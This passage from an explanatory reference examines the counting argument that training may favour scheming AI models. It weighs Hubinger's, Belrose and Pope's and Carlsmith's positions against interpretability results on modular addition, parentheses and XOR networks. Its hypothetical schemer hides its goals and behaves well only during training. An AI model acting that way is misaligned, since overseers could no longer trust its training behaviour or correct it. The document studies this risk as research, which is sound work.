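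Grokking is weaker evidence for this than Hubinger suggests. High accuracy on held-out pairs shows that runs end with the same answers, but not that they use the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' five networks all grokked but used five different sets of frequencies. Hubinger distinguishes the two questions in a footnote, saying that runs with the same training behavior may or may not converge to the same algorithm or generalize in the same way. In another footnote, he attributes grokking mostly to weight decay, although Power and colleagues also observed it in a run without weight decay.

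*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), breaks path dependence down into eight questions for experiments. Two of these are how much models trained with different seeds differ in behavior and internal representations, and whether such differences form a continuous range or a few distinct clusters. Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic and do not use results on seeds as evidence for either picture. They mention "grokking-like phase transitions" only as a possible cause of low path dependence, since such a transition could erase what a network learned earlier.

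They also hypothesize that path dependence has a common factor across tasks and architectures. If it does, small networks could indicate, though not prove, what to expect from large ones. A commenter on the post added that low path dependence is hard to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Researchers can test small arithmetic networks on every input, which shows whether two networks give the same answers but not whether they use the same mechanism.

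Hubinger makes the counting argument for the case where training has low path dependence. For high path dependence, he instead compares how many steps it takes to reach each class of models and how quickly each step improves performance. Evidence that different seeds lead to very different models would therefore weaken the counting argument's assumption of low path dependence. It would not refute his conclusion, because he expects training to favor deceptive models in both cases.

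### The same argument applied to memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary networks:

1. A network must compute a fairly specific function to give correct answers beyond its training data.
2. A network that merely fits the training data can do almost anything on other inputs.
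3. In this sense, more networks overfit than generalize.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a network that overfits.

They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. The training set contained 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that give the right answers on those 992 has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of these functions fail on the other problems, yet the trained network generalized. The same calculation for Zhong and colleagues' networks, with p = 59 and 696 held-out pairs, gives more than 10¹²³² ways to fill in the missing answers, only one of which is correct.

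The count also suggests that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope say that wider networks usually generalize better, and never generalize worse when their settings are suitably scaled.

Their objection is compatible with the premise that the training data leaves the result open. They cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the bad solutions were usually close by in weight space. The experiment supports the premise that many solutions fit the data, but it undermines inferring how probable solutions are from how many there are.

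Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor one. The probabilities then depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the only two options are "it happens" and "it does not", every event gets 50%. They think the hazy version of the argument fails for the same reason, since there are also many ways to overfit. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

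They also challenge the idea that a model has an inner goal that the training data might not determine. In their view, we describe patterns in behavior when we talk about goals, so an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior would change in some possible situation. On this view, two models can still behave alike in training and have different goals, as long as they would behave differently in other situations.

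The comparison with memorization is limited, however, because a network that has only stored its training answers does badly on held-out data, whereas a schemer would do well on held-out data that resembled its training data. The success of ordinary networks shows that counting functions gives bad predictions, but it doesn't directly show which of two models training would produce when both generalize. Networks also sometimes memorize, as those trained on modular addition did with too few training pairs or too little weight decay.

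### Counting functions or parameters

Carlsmith and Hubinger both replied in the comments below Belrose and Pope's essay. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but still thought the numbers mattered. He argued that if a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, that is enough to take seriously the possibility that Bob ate Chinese food, even if Bob did not choose at random. He had no strong reason to think that training actively favors non-schemers, and he wanted Belrose and Pope to argue for that directly if they had evidence.

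Hubinger objected that they had counted functions when they should have counted parameter settings. A function here is a list of answers, one for every possible input. A parameter setting assigns a value to every weight. Many settings can compute the same function because, for example, reordering a network's hidden units does not change its answers. If all settings are equally likely, a function that many settings compute is more probable than one that few compute.

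His example is a set of points on a straight line. A learner could fit the line, or it could memorize each point and give any output elsewhere. There seems to be only one way to fit the line and a vast number of ways to memorize the points, but Hubinger replied that a huge number of programs draw the same line. One can take the shortest such program and add any amount of irrelevant text to it.

The formal version imagines a computer that reads a program from an endless string of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program of n bits appears at the start of such a string with probability

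2⁻ⁿ

A 10-bit program therefore has a probability of 1/1,024, the same as 1,024 different 20-bit programs combined. With this weighting, simple solutions can outweigh a larger number of complicated ones, so we can use the count to predict that networks generalize. Hubinger used the same idea to explain why larger networks do better. They can also represent simple algorithms that need more computation, so training has a better chance of finding a simple algorithm.

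Belrose replied that a rule that favors short programs so strongly is no longer indifferent, and that reasoning about idealized computers need not apply to neural networks. She rejected indifference in general, over parameters as well as functions. In her view, the right measure is the actual distribution of a network's initial weights. She would not call a calculation based on that distribution a counting argument, though she allowed that this might be a matter of terminology.

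Others questioned whether Hubinger had counted parameters. He said that the counting arguments he likes had always been about parameters, but one commenter pointed out that his talk had counted only one fully aligned model. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so that cannot be a count of settings. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. In the talk, he had said that "model space" usually meant either the weights or the functions over all inputs.

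A different comment was that Hubinger's formal argument assumed only one goal that was not long-term would perform well enough in training, whereas a network might represent many quantities that closely track reward. Hubinger agreed that he had assumed this and defended it as a simplification. If many short-term goals perform well enough, schemers lose some of their advantage in numbers.

By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that giving every function equal weight is a poor model of training. The counting argument therefore requires evidence that schemers are more probable under the distribution that training produces, and the number of possible goals does not provide it.

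### Arithmetic networks in the debate

Nobody seems to have cited the clock and pizza algorithms in print as evidence for or against the premise. Hubinger gave his talk a year before Zhong and colleagues described the pizza, though posts on AI safety were still linking to the talk in February 2026. He uses arithmetic results about generalization, as do Belrose and Pope, and neither use depends on how a network computes its answers.

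Research on path dependence has since returned to modular addition. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract, compares two ways of learning the same task: grokking and "steady" learning, in which performance on training and test data improves together. The researchers induced both in modular addition, a standard image-recognition task and a physics task, and used interpretability methods to compare them. This tests whether the route through training affects the result, which is closer to Hebbar and Hubinger's questions than to the counting argument.

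Work on networks trained on groups bears more directly on the debate. With the counting argument in mind, researchers have trained networks on only the entries that two groups' multiplication tables share. This data fits both tables, and networks trained on it can give different answers to new inputs, so they can differ in behavior as well as mechanism.

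## Whether several mechanisms for one task support the premise

The counting argument assumes that good performance in training does not determine a model's mechanism or its behavior on new inputs. Modular addition is a hard test for this premise because each pair of inputs has only one correct answer. Networks trained with the same settings still learned different frequencies, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that some networks also compute the answer in different steps.

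The argument for the premise extends this result to more complex tasks. If training data does not determine which mechanism a network learns even for addition, it should constrain a language model's mechanisms less. A language model's training covers a tiny share of the inputs it will later receive, and its tasks often have many acceptable answers.

This step is plausible but doesn't follow automatically, because a richer task also constrains a network in more ways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained perceptrons to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that they could search systematically for explanations of how each one works. When they widened the two hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of valid explanations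 rose from 38 to 910,000. When they kept the size fixed and trained a network on several gates at once, the number fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. A language model is larger but also has more tasks to learn, and these differences would have opposite effects on the number of explanations. The study also counted explanations for one trained network, not the different networks that training could produce.

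### Different steps, same answers

The clock and pizza networks give the same answer to every possible input, whereas a schemer would have to act differently from a well-behaved model in some situation. Arithmetic networks therefore support only the part of the premise about mechanism. They provide no evidence that behavior on new inputs also varies, because the task has no new inputs to test.

The best reply comes from tasks where training leaves some inputs out. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built such a task, in which a network has to accept or reject sequences of parentheses. Two rules fit all the training examples. The counting rule accepts a sequence if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one.

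| Sequence | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | accept | accept | yes |
| `((()` | reject | reject | yes |
| `())(` | accept | reject | no |

The researchers trained 270 small transformers and varied the depth, the number of attention heads, the weight decay, the initial weights and the order of the data. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the kinds seen in training. On 1,000 sequences of the kind excluded from training, the networks fell into distinct groups. One group accepted nearly all of these sequences, as the counting rule does, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule does. Networks with two or three layers could end up in either group, depending on the settings and the seed.

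A third, smaller group, all one-layer networks trained without weight decay, accepted any excluded sequence that began with an opening parenthesis. This shortcut is wrong for half of the sequences that a network should reject in training, so these networks can't have relied on it for familiar inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kinds of sequences they had seen. If this explanation is right, a mechanism can have no measurable effect on familiar inputs and still control the answers to unfamiliar ones.

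Further training can also change these answers. For part of training, some one-layer networks had the accuracy on the excluded sequences that the shortcut would give, but they later settled on the counting rule.

A similar split appeared among 79 small language models trained to turn English statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary verb. All the models were perfect on such sentences, but they fell into two groups on sentences where the two rules give different results.

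Networks that perform equally well in training can therefore behave differently on new inputs, and the difference can follow a consistent rule. But Li and colleagues deliberately created this ambiguity by removing every example that distinguished the rules. Ordinary training data may contain less ambiguity, or ambiguity of a different kind. A network that counts parentheses also has no goal to hide, so the experiment supports the premise but gives no further reason to expect scheming itself.

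### Noise and damage

Researchers can also look for hidden differences by disturbing a network, as Zhong and colleagues did in their test with a single circle. The two intact networks give identical answers, but in this test only Model A's accuracy depended on the difference between the inputs.

The idealized formulas predict a similar contrast under noise. With p = 59 and the frequencies 3, 15 and 17, the clock formula puts the correct answer's logit 1.06 above the next highest for every pair of inputs. The pizza formula gives the same margin when the inputs are equal, but only 0.16 when they differ by 10. (These figures are this reference's own calculation.) Random errors in the logits would therefore cause many more mistakes on some pairs than on others in an ideal pizza network, but not in an ideal clock network. The margin should vary less in real pizza networks, because the doubled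 waves that Yip and colleagues found increase it on the pairs where it is smallest.

Li and colleagues forced every attention head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly. This lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on excluded ones. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A researcher who damages a network but tests it only on familiar inputs can therefore miss a mechanism that matters on other inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits make up for the damage on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

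Networks can also differ in certified robustness, which measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not change the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest values. For comparison, it cites an earlier study of 50 image classifiers whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%. The seed may therefore affect robustness much more than accuracy, although the figures come from different experiments. Different mechanisms could cause this spread, but so could different weight sizes within a single mechanism.

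### Data, setup and seed

Much of the variation among arithmetic networks depends on the training setup. The data and setup together may therefore determine what a network learns even where the data alone does not. Developers choose the setup, so their training process might produce only one kind of model even if many kinds fit their data.

In the parentheses task, however, even the data and setup together do not determine which rule a network learns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained 100 networks on Li and colleagues' original data, using ten seeds and ten data orders. Most learned the counting rule, but some learned the nesting rule.

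It is also hard to predict which rule a setup will favor, so developers can know that the setup matters without knowing which setup to choose. Li and colleagues found that weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers but the nesting rule more common in networks with two.

Wang and Murfet then changed the data without adding any example on which the rules disagree. They made two kinds of sequence with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, which both rules reject. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra parentheses of one kind, and their closing parentheses tend to come early. They trained 100 new networks on each version of the data and measured how often the networks rejected the excluded sequences, as the nesting rule requires.

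| Training data | Average share of excluded sequences rejected | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% | Mostly counting, some nesting |
| With more almost nested sequences | 0.4% | Counting in all 100 networks |
| With more almost equal sequences | 49.7% | More nesting than before |

Both rules fit the data perfectly in all three cases, but the share of networks that learned each rule changed greatly. The claim that training data leaves the result open is therefore ambiguous, because data can fit two rules and still make it practically certain that a network will learn one of them. The premise is much easier to defend if it means only that both rules fit the data, but a counting argument also depends on how likely networks are to learn each rule.

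Wang and Murfet chose the added sequences using a theory of why training prefers one of two equally accurate solutions. The theory gives each solution a local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the nearby weights. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the solution's own by less than some small amount. Halving that amount shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of

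2^λ

A solution with a low λ therefore leaves more freedom to vary the weights. If solutions A and B have the same loss on n training examples, the odds in favor of A are roughly

n^(λ_B − λ_A)

With a million examples and a difference of 0.5, A is about 1,000 times as likely as B. The calculation leaves out smaller terms.

This theory weighs solutions by the volume of parameter settings around them, which is close to what Hubinger asked for when he objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions. But it describes Bayesian learning, and Wang and Murfet call its extension to gradient descent a hypothesis. The almost nested sequences raised λ for the nesting rule alone, as they had predicted. They had also expected the almost equal sequences to raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and by much more for nesting. The data therefore favored nesting for a different reason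 than they had planned.

### Details within one template

If McCracken and colleagues are right that clock and pizza are one algorithm, training on modular addition leaves open only details such as the frequencies and phases. Training would then determine the mechanism for this task, at least as described in general terms.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude more cautiously that their results restore the possibility that the universality hypothesis is true, because clock and pizza no longer count against it. They also acknowledge as a limitation that they studied only modular addition. Removing one counterexample does not establish that networks learn the same mechanism on other tasks.

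A shared template also counts against the premise only if the details that differ between networks are unimportant. They are unimportant in modular addition, because a perfectly accurate network gives the same answers whichever frequencies it uses. But a training saint and a schemer could share a template, since in Hubinger's account they differ mainly in their goals. A researcher who described only what they have in common would find the same algorithm in both and miss the difference that matters for safety.

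This reply means that defenders of the premise can't use the variation in frequencies as evidence that goals vary. If the importance of a detail depends on the task, the variation is compatible with that claim but doesn't support it.

A trained network also may not have a uniquely identifiable mechanism. Méloux and colleagues examined one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR without the rest. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 interpretations of what its units compute. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. No network in their wider experiments had just one circuit with one interpretation.

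If thousands of explanations can fit one network, finding different explanations for two networks does not establish that the networks differ. Nor does finding one explanation that fits every network establish that they all work the same way, because many other explanations may fit them too. In the dispute over the reorderings of five objects, for example, two teams explained the same kind of network in different ways, and both explanations passed many tests.

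But the arithmetic studies test their explanations more strictly than the XOR study does. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a circuit has little to reproduce. Zhong and colleagues compared their formulas with all of Model A's logits and checked predictions about damaged networks. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different places in a network as two incompatible explanations. The steps are the same in both places, though the difference in location would matter to someone who wanted to edit the network.

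*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines this question in real models and finds that the group of neurons sufficient for an answer need not be unique. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Switching neurons off also led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activity with resampled values did.

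The debate about scheming may not require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that explanations could be judged by whether they help predict or control a model, and Li and colleagues prioritize prediction. They identified attention heads that tracked misplaced closing parentheses in familiar sequences. Networks with such heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule on excluded sequences. Yet when the researchers flattened the attention patterns, networks with the most common type of these heads followed the rule more closely, so the heads helped predict that a network would follow the rule even though they hindered it.

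### Counting sets of frequencies

Even if training can produce several results, the number of possible results determines their probabilities only under certain conditions. One can work out these conditions for the frequencies in modular addition. The following calculation is this report's own.

With p = 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies and 3,654 ways to choose three of them. Many of these choices differ only in how the numbers are labeled. Suppose that we multiply every number by 20, modulo 59. Addition still works, because if a + b = c, then 20a + 20b = 20c. We can now take a trained network and give each number t the embedding that used to belong to 20t, and do the same with the output weights. The new network still answers every pair correctly, but each frequency k has become 20k. If the old network used the frequencies 3, 15 and 17, the new one uses 1, 5 and 14 (all modulo 59):

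- 20 × 3 = 60 = 1
- 20 × 15 = 300 = 5
- 20 × 17 = 340 = 45, which is equivalent to 14

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the same kind of relabeling to compare neurons with different frequencies.

Any multiplier from 1 to 58 will do. A multiplier and its negative have the same effect on the frequencies, so there are 29 different relabelings, including the one that changes nothing. Each of the other 28, if we apply it repeatedly, takes a frequency through all 29 values before it returns to the start. None of them can therefore map a set of three frequencies onto itself. Each set belongs to a class of 29 sets that relabeling turns into one another, and the number of classes is

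3,654 / 29 = 126

All 126 classes fit the single template that McCracken and colleagues propose. The number of solutions is therefore 3,654, 126 or one, depending on what counts as a solution.

The choice of unit matters for anyone who wants to turn the count into a probability. Imagine a rival procedure with ten variants, none of which changes under relabeling. If all solutions are equally likely, the chance that a network uses three waves rather than the rival depends on how we count:

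| What counts as one solution | Three waves | Rival | Chance of three waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set of frequencies or a variant | 3,654 | 10 | 99.7% |
| A class under relabeling | 126 | 10 | 92.6% |
| A general procedure | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The networks are the same in every row. This is a numerical version of Belrose and Pope's objection to the principle of indifference.

### When equal weights are justified

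Within each of the 126 classes, equal weights are justified. The reason is a symmetry in the way the networks start and learn. It requires three conditions:

- The initial weights for all the numbers come from the same random distribution.
- The training set contains all the pairs or a random sample of them.
- The optimizer applies the same rule to every number's weights.

Relabeling then turns any training run into an equally likely run that ends with the relabeled frequencies, so all 29 sets in a class must have the same probability.

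Each single frequency is also equally likely to be kept, because relabeling can turn any frequency into any other. A network that keeps three of the 29 frequencies has a 3/29 chance, or about 10%, of keeping any particular one.

The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with p = 113 allow a rough check of whether some frequencies are more likely to be learned than others. The networks used 20 frequencies in total. If all 56 frequencies were equally likely, we would expect about 2.8 cases in which two networks share a frequency, and there were three. This gives no sign that some frequencies are more likely, though five networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

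The symmetry does not connect sets in different classes, such as {1, 2, 4} and {1, 5, 14}, so training may well favor one class over the other. With p = 91, McCracken and colleagues found that networks with frequency 2 were less likely to have frequencies 1 and 4 as well. The chance that two independently trained networks with three frequencies each learn the same set could therefore be as low as 1 in 3,654, if all the classes are equally likely, or as high as 1 in 29, if every network ends up in the same class.

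Whether equal weighting is correct also depends on what one knows about a run. It is correct before the seed is known, but Ding and colleagues found that frequencies with a strong initial signal were more likely to remain, so someone who had seen the starting embedding could make a better prediction.

The symmetry is also incomplete when p is composite. The multiplier then can't share a factor greater than 1 with p, or the relabeling would give several numbers the same label. For p = 91, no permitted multiplier turns frequency 1 into frequency 7, so the two need not be equally likely.

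For S₅, the group of reorderings of five objects, no such symmetry links different representations. The only relabelings that preserve its multiplication rule come from renaming the five objects, which changes the axes used to write a representation's matrices but does not turn one representation into another. So there is no reason to expect equal counts, and Chughtai and colleagues did not find them.

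The group of reorderings of six objects is unusual in having an additional relabeling, which exchanges the standard representation with another of dimension 5. If the three conditions hold, training should produce these two representations equally often. Chughtai and colleagues trained only four networks of each architecture on this group, too few to test the prediction.

Belrose and Pope say that dice give each number the same chance only because people build them that way. Similarly, researchers draw the initial weights for every number from the same distribution. In both cases, the equal probabilities come from a known feature of the process, not from ignorance about it. Giving two options equal probability is justified if some transformation turns one into the other and leaves the task, the distribution of the training data, the distribution of the initial weights and the optimizer unchanged.

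Some goals in the counting argument might come close to meeting this condition. Suppose one schemer wants paperclips and another wants staples. If exchanging the two words throughout the training data would make little difference, the two schemers should be about equally likely. But this symmetry, like the one within a class of frequencies, doesn't determine how likely schemers are compared with other models.

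Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and that the argument needs a measure over goals rather than a literal count. No known symmetry provides a measure that covers both schemers and training saints. The two differ in how far into the future their goals extend and in how much reasoning they need to do well in training. Exchanging one goal for another doesn't remove those differences.
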